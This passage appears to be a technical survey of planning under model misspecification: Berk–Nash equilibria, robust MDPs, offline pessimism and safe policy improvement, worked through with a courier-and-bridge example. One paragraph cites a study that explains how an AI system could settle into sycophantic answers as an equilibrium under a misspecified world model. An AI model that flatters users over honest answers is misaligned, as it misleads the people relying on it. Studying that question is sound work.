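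The plan with the fixed belief was too optimistic because it did not account for what the new state would reveal about the investment. Learning itself does no harm here. A planner that averages the kernels in its posterior and treats the average as the true kernel can be too optimistic in the same way, even if its model class contains the true kernel.

As a result, a patient Bayesian may choose the safe option forever even though no Berk–Nash equilibrium includes it. Exhaustive learning rules out such cases by requiring a limiting belief that Bayes' rule would leave unchanged after any action in any state, for every next state the agent considers possible. An agent with such a belief expects to learn nothing more, whatever it does. The belief can still be wrong, since an agent certain of a false model also expects to learn nothing.

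### When behaviour converges to an equilibrium

In their preprint, Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's strategy and the frequencies of state-action pairs converge, the limit is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, provided that the agent is impatient enough or the steady state satisfies exhaustive learning. The impatience condition has little practical use because it requires a discount factor of at most g/(2M+g), where g is the smallest gap between the best and next-best immediate rewards and M is the largest reward. For the courier's two routes, this bound is 0.2/2.2, or 0.09, while the actual discount factor is 0.99. Esponda and Pouzo note that their threshold may not be the sharpest possible.

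The published version gives conditions that are easier to check. It assumes that the frequencies converge and that all best-fitting models agree about the visited pairs. The limit is then an equilibrium if the agent believes that the current state has no effect on the future, as the monopolist does, or if the best-fitting models also agree about the unvisited pairs. The limit is also an equilibrium if the agent's intended strategy converges and every state keeps occurring. A courier who always takes the road meets none of these three conditions, because the courier knows that being stranded is permanent, never visits that state and has no data to determine how risky the bridge is.

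One way to exclude beliefs that persist only for lack of evidence is to require the agent to take every action with at least a small probability, then let that minimum shrink to zero. The resulting limits, which the preprint calls perfect equilibria, exclude the case of the monopolist who never tries the high price. To guarantee that a perfect equilibrium exists, the preprint assumes that every state can be reached from every other. This assumption fails if a courier can be stranded for good, and small random experiments then also carry the risk that the agent wants to avoid.

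None of these theorems shows that behaviour will converge, and there may be more than one equilibrium it can converge to. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a model at random from its current belief and acts optimally for that model. With two actions and two wrong models, each model may fit best when the agent takes the action that is optimal under that model. The agent then ends up in one of two equilibria, with probabilities that the paper derives. Two agents running the same algorithm in the same environment can therefore become certain of different models.

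*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same theory to AI systems with misspecified world models. In its example, a system chooses between a sycophantic and an honest answer. Two parameters determine whether sycophancy, honesty, both or neither is an equilibrium action. If neither is, the system can cycle between them. With a correct model, exactly one action is an equilibrium unless the two tie. The theory therefore gives a reason why a system could remain sycophantic while optimising correctly under its own model. Whether it explains the behaviour of real systems depends on how well two actions and a simple model class represent them.

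*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) describes a related danger in linear control. When the model is misspecified, the estimate converges to the best fit under the exploration policy, and the remaining error may lie in a direction to which the control cost is very sensitive.

In a 2022 paper, revised as *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Anderson, Duanmu, Ghosh and Khan made the equilibrium concept easier to apply by extending the existence theorem to infinite state and action spaces. The proof for finite spaces does not carry over directly, because the ratio between the true and assumed probability densities can be unbounded, even for two normal distributions with different variances. The extension covers normally distributed shocks and unbounded rewards, which are standard in finance.

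Ghosh gives conditions under which a change that makes the agent choose higher actions at any given belief also raises the lowest and highest equilibrium estimates. These predictions do not require a formula for the equilibrium. The paper also bounds the long-run loss from misspecification. In one harmless case, the agent wrongly assumes that shocks are normal but still correctly learns how persistent the process is.

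*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) turns the search for an equilibrium into a two-level optimisation problem. One level finds the best policy for a model, and the other finds the model that best fits the data from that policy. Zhu and Han add a reward for randomness, so that small changes in the model no longer cause jumps in the policy. The reward also gives every action some probability. Since they assume that every policy keeps visiting every state, every state-action pair has some weight in the fit. But an action that looks bad may still get very little weight, and the assumption excludes permanent failures.

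### An agent that suspects its model

The agents in these examples never doubt that the truth is among their models, but an agent that looks for signs of misspecification can find some. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) proposes an updating rule that brings the belief closer to the truth, or at least no further away, exactly when Bayes' rule fails to find it. If the belief under this rule does not converge to a single parameter, the model must be misspecified. Competition might also weed out agents with bad models. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) studies when misspecified inference can survive, judged by the payoffs agents actually earn when they interact. Neither approach produces data about actions that no agent takes.

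Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from an agent that knows its model may be wrong and wants decisions that are robust to this. Given a reference kernel P̂, their multiplier criterion replaces the expected value of the next state by

min over distributions q of [E_q(V) + λ·KL(q ‖ P̂)] = −λ ln Σ P̂(s'|s,a) e^(−V(s')/λ).

The agent plans as if an adversary could change the probabilities, subject to a penalty that grows with the distance from the reference model. When λ is small, the penalty is small and the agent is cautious. As λ grows, the criterion approaches certainty equivalence. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) treats λ as an index of the fear of misspecification and extends the criterion to a set of reference models. It separates this fear from uncertainty about which model in the set is right. An agent that plans for the worst model in the set, but considers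 none outside it, is cautious about that uncertainty and neutral towards misspecification.

For the courier who ignores the weather and estimates the bridge's risk at 0.00149, the criterion turns a bad decision into a reasonable one. At any λ below about 82, the courier takes the road. At λ = 50, for example, the courier plans as if the risk were about 0.0073, five times the estimate. The cautious courier still misses the best policy, which is to cross only in calm weather. The data also don't determine which λ to use.

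Caution of this kind also depends on the reference model. The courier with 100 clean crossings estimated the risk at exactly 0. Every model in which the bridge can fail is at an infinite KL divergence from that reference, so the adversary can never choose one, and the courier crosses the bridge however small λ is.

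## Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust MDP replaces the KL penalty of the multiplier criterion with a set of transition kernels that the planner chooses. The set can include kernels in which the bridge fails, even though the courier's log of 100 crossings contains no failure. A policy's robust value is its value under the worst kernel in the set, and the planner picks the policy with the highest robust value. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes this as a game in which the planner announces a policy and an adversary then picks the kernel under which that policy earns least.

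A natural set for the courier contains every risk consistent with the log at 95% confidence. For the bridge, this is every p from 0 to 0.0295. At p = 0.0295, the worst case, the bridge is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9705), or about 25.5. The log also contains about 99,900 road trips without a failure, so the road's risk is at most 0.00003 at the same confidence, and its worst-case value is 79.8. The robust planner therefore takes the road, whereas the certainty-equivalent planner chose the bridge.

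### The robust Bellman equation

Let 𝒫(s,a) be the set of rows that the planner considers possible at the pair (s,a). The best robust value then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ p(s')V(s')].

This is the ordinary planning equation with one extra minimisation at each pair. Recomputing V from the right-hand side multiplies any error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 an initial error of 100 falls below 0.005 after 1,000 rounds.

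The equation takes the worst row at each pair separately, so it gives the right answer only if the kernel formed by these rows belongs to the set. Rectangularity guarantees this by requiring that the adversary's choice at one pair never restricts its choice at another. Iyengar's proof works backwards from the last step. Whatever row the adversary picks now, its later options stay the same, so the rest of the problem has a single worst-case value that the planner can use. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, also start from the worry that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities. Iyengar credits an earlier report of theirs with a robust version of the equation, but objects that they had not shown that its solution is the robust value.

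Suppose the courier's route crosses one bridge in the morning and another in the evening. An inspector has found that one of them strands couriers with probability 0.002 and the other is safe, but has not said which. Under either possible kernel, the daily risk is 0.002 and the route is worth 83.5, more than the road. But the robust Bellman equation assigns a risk of 0.002 to each bridge. This raises the daily risk to 0.004 and lowers the route's computed value to 71.6, so the courier takes the road because of a kernel the inspector has ruled out.

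Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the equation is correct for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the convex hull of the set (the set together with all averages of its members) is rectangular.

A weaker form of the condition is enough, though. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) allow the adversary to choose separately at each state but not for each action. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) studies sets of this kind in which the actions at a state share one error budget. Suppose two bridges lead to the same place. If the adversary can set each bridge's risk separately, up to 0.004, both are worth 71.6. If the two risks together can be at most 0.004, a courier who flips a coin every morning to choose a bridge faces a risk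 of at most 0.002 and is guaranteed at least 83.5. Always using the same bridge still guarantees only 71.6, so the courier has to randomise to get the higher guarantee.

Memory can also help if the set is not convex. If one bridge carries all the risk and the other is safe, the courier does better to flip the coin once and always use the bridge it selects. The expected value is then halfway between 100 and 71.6, or 85.8. Grand-Clément gives similar examples in which the best policy depends on the history.

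### The worst row in an L1 ball

The most common sets contain all rows within an L1 distance ψ of the estimated row. To find the worst row in such a set, the planner sorts the next states by their value V, adds ψ/2 to the probability of the worst one, and removes the same total from the others, starting with the best and moving to the next best if that runs out. The amount is ψ/2 because moving probability from one state to another counts twice in the L1 distance. No other row in the set gives a lower expected value, since moving a given amount of probability lowers the expected value most when it goes from the best state to the worst.

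For example, suppose four next states have values 100, 80, 40 and 0 and estimated probabilities 0.05, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. The expected value is 65. With ψ = 0.2, the planner moves 0.1 of the probability to the state worth 0, taking all 0.05 from the best state and the other 0.05 from the second best. The probabilities become 0, 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15, and the expected value drops to 56. At the courier's bridge, with ψ = 0.059, the planner moves 0.0295 from "home" to "stranded".

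Sorting is fast, so robust planning takes little more computation than ordinary planning. For several families of sets, Iyengar finds that the computation increases by a factor that is typically logarithmic in the number of states. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) gives fast algorithms for weighted L1 balls, including the case where the actions at a state share a budget.

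The worst-case values depend heavily on the radius. If the courier sized both balls with the general L1 bound instead of the exact limit for rare failures, the worst-case value would fall to 6.9 for the bridge and to 56 for the road, even after 99,900 road trips without a failure.

### Why the robust value is a lower bound

Fix a policy, and let V̂ be its robust value and V its true value. Suppose the true row belongs to the set at every pair. The worst row gives an expected next value no higher than the true row does, so at each state

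V̂ ≤ R + γPV̂.

The true value satisfies V = R + γPV. Subtracting gives V̂ − V ≤ γP(V̂ − V). Let m be the largest value of V̂ − V over all states. Then m ≤ γm, which is possible only if m ≤ 0, so the robust value never exceeds the true one.

If the set contains the true row at all state-action pairs at once with probability 1−δ, then with the same probability every policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its true value, including the policy that the planner picks after seeing the data. The optimiser's curse does no harm because all the lower bounds hold together. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) builds such a set by allowing each of the SA pairs a failure probability of δ/(SA). For the courier's two routes, splitting the 5% evenly lowers the bridge's guarantee from 25.5 to 21.8 and the road's from 79.8 to 79.7.

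Separate 95% bounds do not give this guarantee. Suppose 200 bridges each have a true risk of 0.005, which makes them worth 66.9, and the log contains 1,200 crossings of each. A clean record would put a bridge's 95% limit just below the break-even risk, for a robust value of 80.2. Any one bridge has only a 0.24% chance of a clean record, so a single bound would mislead the planner far less often than the 5% allowed. But the chance that at least one of the 200 has a clean record is 39%. The planner then chooses such a bridge, because it has the highest robust value, and relies on a false guarantee of 80.2. If the 5% error probability is divided among the 200 bridges, a clean record guarantees only 59.5, and the planner stays on the road.

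### The charge of over-caution

Planning for the worst model in a rectangular set means choosing each state's worst case separately, which assumes that every row of the transition matrix is at its worst at the same time. This is very unlikely if the errors are independent. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) make this objection in *Robust Markov Decision Process*.

Suppose a plan passes through 100 state-action pairs once each, the estimated next value at each pair has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and there is no discounting. Bounds that hold at all 100 pairs at once with 95% confidence must allow an error of 3.3 at each, so the robust planner subtracts about 330 from the plan's value. But the errors largely cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 10 and exceeds 16.4 just 5% of the time. The planner therefore subtracts about 20 times more than it needs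 to for 95% confidence in the plan's value.

This comparison assumes that someone fixed the plan before seeing the data. If the planner instead chooses between two equally good actions at each of the 100 steps and always takes the one with the higher estimate, each chosen estimate is 0.56 too high on average, and the total is 56 too high. The allowance of 16.4 that was enough for a fixed plan would almost never be enough here. The planner would need about 70, roughly four times as much. The rectangular set, which now covers 200 pairs, subtracts about 350, so it is still about five times too cautious.

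### Tying the rows together

The obvious remedy is a set that excludes implausible combinations of rows. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that such sets arise naturally when rows share parameters or when the set is a joint confidence region for the whole kernel. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a simple example in which all rows share one error budget.

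Planning with these sets is hard in general. Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating it is NP-hard too. Grand-Clément gives a short proof in which a traveller moves between n towns and earns 1 on each visit to the home town. The adversary sets the transition probabilities along the existing roads, but for each town, the probabilities of arriving there from all the towns must also add up to 1, so the adversary can't choose the rows of the transition matrix independently. The adversary can keep the traveller away from home for n steps at a time only if some round trip visits every town exactly once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is known to be NP-hard.

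Some coupled sets remain tractable, such as factor models, in which each row is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions that the adversary chooses. For example, every bridge might be a known mixture of one calm-weather and one windy-weather distribution. Goyal and Grand-Clément propose this model as an answer to over-caution. However, Grand-Clément shows that if the rewards do not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst case under the factor model as under the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The coupling alone therefore does not make the plan less cautious, and any gain must come from narrower limits on each row, for example because many pairs contribute data on the same few distributions. If the rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor.

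Another model is called "lightning does not strike twice". The adversary may depart from the estimated kernel at most k times along a trajectory, and the planner keeps count. If the courier's estimate is a risk of 0 and the adversary can raise it to 0.0295 on at most seven days, crossing every day is still worth 81.8, more than the road. With eight such days it is worth 79.6. This model suits occasional shocks such as storms, but it fits estimation error poorly, because if the estimate of the bridge's risk is too low, it is too low on every crossing. The planner must also observe each departure to count it, and a courier who gets home safely cannot tell whether the risk that day was 0 or 0.0295.

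### Percentiles and Bayesian sets

The percentile criterion sets a limit on the policy's total value instead of on each row. Given a posterior distribution over kernels, the planner looks for the policy with the largest number y such that

Pr(true value ≥ y | data) ≥ 1−δ.

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) attributes this criterion to Delage and Mannor. It lets errors in different rows cancel, so in the example with 100 pairs, the allowance would grow with the square root of the number of pairs instead of the number itself. If the prior is right, choosing the policy after seeing the data also introduces no bias, for the same reason that posterior means remove the optimiser's curse. But finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, so researchers approximate it with robust MDPs. The criterion also does not account for how bad the remaining 5% of cases are.

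For the courier it changes almost nothing, because only one uncertain row matters and no other error can cancel its error. With a uniform prior on p, the bridge's 5th percentile is 25.7 and its robust value is 25.5. Its posterior mean is only about 60, so a Bayesian with this prior would take the road even without being especially cautious. A prior under which most bridges are safe could reverse that decision.

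Petrik and Russell keep the rectangular set but make it smaller. Their first method draws samples from the posterior for each state-action pair and uses the smallest L1 ball around the posterior mean that contains the true transition row with probability 1−δ/(SA). This helps when the prior is informative.

Their second method does not require the set to contain the true row. The proof of the lower bound needs only one inequality at each pair, that the worst row in the set gives V̂ an expected value no higher than the true row does. A confidence region ensures this for every value function, but the proof uses it only for V̂, the robust value function of the chosen policy. Petrik and Russell therefore start with one candidate value function and build the smallest ball that satisfies the inequality for it with the required probability. They solve the resulting robust MDP, add its value function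 to the list of candidates, and repeat until the inequality holds for the solution's own value function. The loop may never end, in which case the planner can use the first method at the pairs where the inequality still fails.

Knowing the order of the next states by value also allows a smaller L1 radius, because the adversary always moves probability from the highest-valued states to the lowest. With 50 states, 4 actions and 95% confidence, Petrik and Russell's formula for this case reduces the radius by almost half.

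### What caution costs on average

The courier's example is small enough to compare the two planners exactly. Suppose many couriers each have a log of 100 bridge crossings. Under certainty equivalence, a courier crosses only if the log contains no failure. A robust planner with 95% confidence never crosses, because 100 crossings are too few to establish that the bridge is safe enough. In the table, the road's value is set to exactly 80.

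| True risk p | True value of the bridge | Share who cross under certainty equivalence | Average value, certainty equivalence | Average value, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 80 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 90% | 89.9 | 80 |
| 0.005 | 66.9 | 61% | 72.1 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 37% | 69.1 | 80 |
| 0.02 | 33.6 | 13% | 73.8 | 80 |
| 0.03 | 25.2 | 5% | 77.4 | 80 |

The robust planner loses as much as 20 when the bridge is safe, while certainty equivalence loses at most about 11 on average, when the risk is near 0.009. Certainty equivalence is therefore better here if methods are judged by their largest average loss. The robust planner, however, protects each courier. At p = 0.02, 13% of couriers using certainty equivalence choose a route worth only 33.6, whereas no courier using the robust planner chooses a route worth less than 80. The choice between the methods depends on whether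 the firm can offset one courier's loss with another's gain.

The confidence level controls this trade-off, but only coarsely. To make the robust planner cross after 100 clean crossings, the courier would have to lower the confidence level from 95% to 22%. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) describe the uncertainty with a sequence of nested sets, one for each confidence level, instead of using a single cut-off.

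Petrik and Russell measured how much caution the sets add. They first simulated one transition to five states with values from 1 to 5, using 200 datasets for each sample size and a target of 95% confidence. Planning on the average model gave the estimates closest to the true optimum but no meaningful safety guarantee. Estimates from the general L1 bound and the first Bayesian method never exceeded the true value, although the target allowed this in 5% of cases. Estimates from the second Bayesian method exceeded it in the intended 5% of cases and were closer to the optimum than those from the other two sets.

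Petrik and Russell then tested two full MDPs, the standard test problem RiverSwim and a model of controlling a growing population. The second Bayesian method again gave the tightest guarantees, but none of the robust methods ever overstated the true value. Petrik and Russell conclude that even their best method is too conservative. Since it sizes each ball for one value function, the remaining conservatism probably comes from the union bound and from assuming that all rows are at their worst at the same time.

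### How many samples robustness takes

A planner may also want a policy that tolerates changes after the data collection, such as the difference between a simulator and the real environment. The set then has a fixed size that does not shrink with more data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many samples from the nominal kernel, at the centre of the set, a learner needs to come within ε of the best robust value. For sets that limit the total variation distance at each pair to σ, the answer is

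(1/((1−γ)²ε²)) · min{1/(1−γ), 1/σ} samples per pair,

up to logarithms and for small enough ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formula gives a million samples if σ is at most 0.01, as in ordinary planning, but only 100,000 if σ = 0.1.

Robust values are easier to estimate to a given absolute error because they differ less between states. At every step the adversary can send a share σ of the probability to the worst state. If D is the difference between the best and worst robust values, then D ≤ 1 + γ(1−σ)D, so D is at most 1/(1−γ(1−σ)). For σ = 0.1 this is 9.2 instead of 100, so an error of 1 is a much larger part of the range. To estimate robust values to within 1% of their range, the learner would need about 12 million samples per pair, more than ordinary planning needs for the same relative precision.

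The shape of the set can reverse the result. The χ² divergence adds up the squared differences between two rows, each divided by the nominal probability. With a limit of about 1 on this divergence, Shi and colleagues prove that the learner needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples per pair, or 100 million in the same example. Such a set lets the adversary raise small probabilities many times over. A nominal risk of 0.0001 can rise to 0.0101, which gives the bridge a worst-case value of 50, and a nominal risk of 0.0004 can rise to 0.0204, which gives it a value of 33. The learner therefore has to distinguish two risks whose difference would hardly matter in ordinary planning. If the estimated risk is exactly 0, however, the adversary cannot raise it, so a χ² set gives the courier with 100 clean crossings no more protection than the KL penalty did.

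More recent work extends these guarantees to other settings, mostly for rectangular sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) finds a near-optimal robust policy from about 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its adversary chooses mixtures of unknown kernels that the learner can sample. Extending the method to sets based on the Wasserstein distance remains an open problem. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for long-run average reward, assuming weak communication, which means that any state can be reached from any other under some policy, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The courier's world does not meet this condition, because stranding is permanent.

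### A robust set around a wrong model

A robust set protects against misspecification only if it contains the true model, and a confidence region computed within the wrong model class may not. The courier whose models ignore the wind has a log of 100,000 crossings, 99% of them in calm weather. The estimated risk is 0.00149, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.0017. The robust planner guarantees 85.7 for crossing in all weather, but that policy actually earns 28.4. The limit is correct for the average risk in the log, which is far below the risk on a windy morning. More data would bring the limit closer to that average without correcting the guarantee.

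The planner can widen the set, but the radius has to cover the distance from the fitted model to the truth. On windy mornings that distance is 0.097, about twice the worst-case misspecification of the class. If the set includes risks up to 0.05, the bridge's guarantee drops to 16.8 and the courier takes the road. This avoids the disaster but still misses the policy of crossing only in calm weather, because the widened set allows the same risks in both kinds of weather. The planner also cannot determine how wide the set should be from a log with hardly any windy crossings.

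Rectangular sets do protect against some violations of the Markov assumption. Iyengar's adversary may choose a new row at every visit, depending on the full history, and the lower bound holds against all such choices. Suppose nobody records the weather and windy spells last for several days. The process is then no longer an MDP on the recorded states, and no single kernel describes it. The guarantee of 16.8 for the bridge still holds, as long as the risk on each day, given the history, is at most 0.05. A less cautious set that allows only one fixed kernel would lose this protection.

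## Staying close to the data: pessimism and safe policy improvement

A planner can also be cautious by keeping the estimated kernel and subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever data are scarce, without searching for a worst kernel. This approach, called pessimism, is common in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed log of data and cannot test a policy before using it.

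Learners that can explore are often optimistic instead. R-MAX, an early exploration algorithm that Luo and colleagues describe, assumes that any state-action pair with too few visits gives the highest possible reward, so the planner tries it and learns what it actually does. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains pessimism as the same idea with the sign reversed. A learner with a fixed log can't try such pairs, so it avoids them, even though some may be better than any pair it has enough data on.

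### A penalty at every pair

Let V̂ be the value function that the planner ends up with. The pessimistic algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate the kernel P̂ from the observed frequencies.
2. Compute a penalty u(s,a) for every pair that is at least γ|(P̂−P)V̂|, the largest effect that the model's error there can have on the value.
3. Plan on P̂ with the reward R − u, so that V̂(s) = max over a of [R − u + γP̂V̂], and replace any negative value with 0.

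The second step needs V̂, which the planner doesn't compute until the third. One solution is to bound the L1 error and multiply by half the largest possible range of values. This gives a bound that holds for every V̂. Another is to work backwards from the last time step of a fixed-length episode, as in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020), so that the next time step's values are already available when the planner computes each penalty.

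For the courier with 100 crossings and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the bridge's failure probability is 0.0295. A failure could reduce the value by up to 100, so the penalty is 0.99 × 0.0295 × 100, or about 2.9. The reward for crossing is 1, which leaves a net reward of −1.9. The road's penalty is about 0.003, and its pessimistic value is 79.7, so the courier takes the road.

This penalty is cruder than the robust set because it assumes that every failure forfeits a value of 100. For a courier who faces a risk of 0.0295 every day, a failure forfeits only 25.5. A penalty based on that figure would be about 0.745, making daily crossing worth (1 − 0.745)/0.01 = 25.5, the same as its robust value. With the cruder penalty, the courier needs about 1,480 clean crossings before choosing the bridge, instead of 1,185.

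### Only a good policy's path has to be well known

Suppose the penalties are valid, meaning that γ|(P̂−P)V̂| ≤ u at every pair, and let π̂ be the policy the planner picks. Under π̂'s actions,

V̂ = R − u + γP̂V̂ ≤ R + γPV̂,

because u is at least as large as any overestimate. Where the planner has replaced a negative value with 0, V̂ is still no higher than the true value, since rewards are never negative. By the same argument as for robust values, V̂ is therefore a lower bound on the true value of π̂.

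Now take any other policy π. The planner chose the best action in every state, so V̂ is at least what π's action would have given:

V̂ ≥ R − u + γP̂V̂ ≥ R − 2u + γPV̂.

The first u is the penalty itself, and the second allows for the model having underestimated π's action. Subtracting this from the recursion for V(π) gives V(π) − V̂ ≤ 2u + γP(V(π) − V̂). Adding up these terms along π's path in the true process gives

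V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π) − V̂ ≤ (2/(1−γ)) Σ d_π(s,a) u(s,a), with the sum over all pairs,

where d_π is the occupancy of π. Jin, Yang and Wang state the result for episodes, with the best policy as π, but the argument works for any comparison policy.

The bound does not include the penalties along the path of π̂. Compared with taking the road every day, the courier loses at most 2 × 100 × 0.003 = 0.6, no matter how dangerous the bridge is or how little is known about it. But if the bridge is perfectly safe, the bound on the loss compared with crossing it every day is 2 × 100 × 2.92 = 584. That is too large to guarantee anything, and the courier does lose 20 by staying on the road.

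Jin, Yang and Wang separate the unavoidable errors about the best policy from the effect of the optimiser's curse, which they call spurious correlation, in an ordinary planner's loss. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.5 and 10,000 trials in the log, while 100 other actions each have an average reward of 0 and a single trial. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best of the 100 single trials averages about 2.5, so an ordinary planner almost always picks one of these actions. Penalties that hold for all actions at once with 95% confidence are about 0.03 for the first action and 3.3 for each of the others. A planner that subtracts them from the estimated rewards picks the first action more than 99% of the time.

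The bound of Ross and Bagnell contained a coverage ratio for the best policy and another for the chosen one. Pessimism removes the second. If the penalty is c/√n after n visits, the log contains N transitions and π visits K different pairs, the bound is at most

(2c/(1−γ)) · √(C(π)K/N),

where C(π) is the coverage ratio of π alone. The log can therefore be very uneven, as long as it covers one good policy. Jin, Yang and Wang also prove that, in the worst case for linear models, no method can improve on their guarantee except by factors that depend on the number of features, the horizon and logarithms.

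### Valid everywhere, small only where it matters

A penalty can be valid and very large. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty proportional to H/√n, where H is the number of steps in an episode and n is the number of visits to a state-action pair, and counts an unvisited pair as visited once. With realistic constants and logarithms, the penalty at an unvisited pair exceeds the total reward of an episode. The planner then avoids the pair, which loses no reward if a good policy would avoid it too.

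All the penalties must be valid at once, however. Dividing the 5% failure probability among 200 pairs raises the bridge's penalty from 2.9 to 7.9. This is a modest price, and it changes nothing for the courier. An invalid penalty can be much more expensive. If u is too small by e(s,a) at some pairs, V̂ can exceed the true value of π̂ by as much as

(1/(1−γ)) Σ d_π̂(s,a) e(s,a).

This sum is over the chosen policy's own path, so that policy's coverage ratio matters again. The optimiser's curse also makes the planner especially likely to choose pairs where the penalty is too small.

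*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls penalties based on Hoeffding's inequality overly pessimistic and recommends basing the penalty on the variance of the next state's value instead. The estimated variance after 100 clean crossings is 0, so valid versions of this penalty add a term that shrinks as 1/n. With one common version, the courier needs about 3,400 clean crossings to justify taking the bridge, compared with 235,000 under Hoeffding's inequality.

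### Not doing worse than the current policy

An owner with a working policy may care more about not making things worse than about finding the best policy. Safe policy improvement guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, the new policy earns at least as much as the current one, perhaps minus a small allowance. Pessimism comes close to this guarantee if the current policy produced the log, because the data then cover the states and actions that policy visits well, and the penalties there are small.

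A robust planner can replace a well-tested policy with a worse one. Suppose couriers cross a bridge every day, and the log contains 1,000 crossings without a failure. The risk of failure on each crossing could still be as high as 0.003, which gives the bridge a worst-case value of 77.2. A robust planner would therefore move everyone to a road worth 80. If the bridge is safe, this lowers the true value from 100 to 80.

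Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proposed in 2016 to compare the two policies within each model instead. The planner looks for the policy π that maximises

min over kernels P in the set of [V_P(π) − V_P(π_b)],

where π_b is the current policy, or baseline. The baseline itself scores 0, so the best score is never negative. If the set contains the true kernel, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one. In the example, moving to the road scores 80 − 100 = −20, because the set includes a perfectly safe bridge, and the couriers keep crossing.

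Comparing policies within the same model also lets shared uncertainty cancel. Suppose every courier starts the day on the same ferry, which strands passengers with a probability between 0 and 0.01. The current customer pays 0.8 a day and a new one would pay 1. The current policy is worth between 40.2 and 80, and the new one between 50.25 and 100. A rule that required the new policy's lowest value to exceed the current one's highest would rule out the switch, although the new policy is worth 25% more whatever the probability of being stranded. Within any one model, the new policy is worth at least 10.05 more, so Petrik and co-authors' criterion allows the switch. Finding the policy that scores best on this criterion is NP-hard, so planners have to approximate it in larger problems.

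Laroche and co-authors proposed a simpler method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). The planner sets a minimum number of visits for each state-action pair. At pairs with fewer visits, the new policy must take the action exactly as often as the baseline does, and the planner optimises only the remaining choices. With a minimum of 1,185 visits, the courier whose predecessors crossed the bridge on one morning in a thousand must keep crossing at that rate. At a true risk of 0.01, this policy is worth 79.9, almost as much as never crossing.

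The formal guarantee for such a method again depends on the model's accuracy at the state-action pairs the planner may change. A minimum visit count based on the simulation lemma would be in the billions, as in the earlier example with 200 pairs. The minimum used in practice is far lower, so its protection is supported partly by experience rather than proof.

All these guarantees are relative to the baseline, so keeping the baseline policy counts as safe improvement even when that policy is risky. If the true risk of the bridge that couriers already cross is 0.0029 per crossing, a courier who crosses it every day has a 25% chance of being stranded within a hundred days.

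How much caution costs depends on whether one looks at average or worst results. Suppose many firms each have their own bridge. In 90% of cases it is perfectly safe, and in 10% it has a risk of 0.02. The cautious firms stay on the road, worth 80, unless their log shows with 95% confidence that the bridge is better. Exact calculation gives these true values:

| Crossings in each log | Mean, certainty equivalence | Mean of worst 1%, certainty equivalence | Mean, cautious | Mean of worst 1%, cautious |
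|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.4 | 33.6 | 80 | 80 |
| 300 | 98.0 | 78.9 | 80 | 80 |
| 1,200 | 98.0 | 80 | 98.0 | 80 |

With 100 crossings, certainty equivalence earns much more on average than the cautious rule but leaves the unluckiest firms with less than half of what they had before. With 300, it is almost as safe as the cautious rule and still earns 18 more on average. The cautious firms earn less on average in exchange for a guarantee that holds whatever the risk of failure, including risks just above the break-even point, where 300 crossings would often contain no failure.

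### From MOReL and MOPO to planning without a penalty

Two methods from 2020 applied pessimism to neural network models. MOPO, by Yu and co-authors, replaces the reward R with R − λu, where u is an uncertainty estimate from several networks and λ is a weight the user chooses. MOReL, by Kidambi and co-authors, ends a simulated episode with a large negative reward when its networks' predictions differ too much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents both as standard examples of model-based offline learning.

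Choosing λ is a problem for a learner that cannot test its policies. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such penalties need careful tuning. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) write in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods, including the best-performing ones, rely on trials in the real environment for this tuning. A firm that tries ten values of λ by sending couriers out under each one loses the protection that offline learning was meant to provide.

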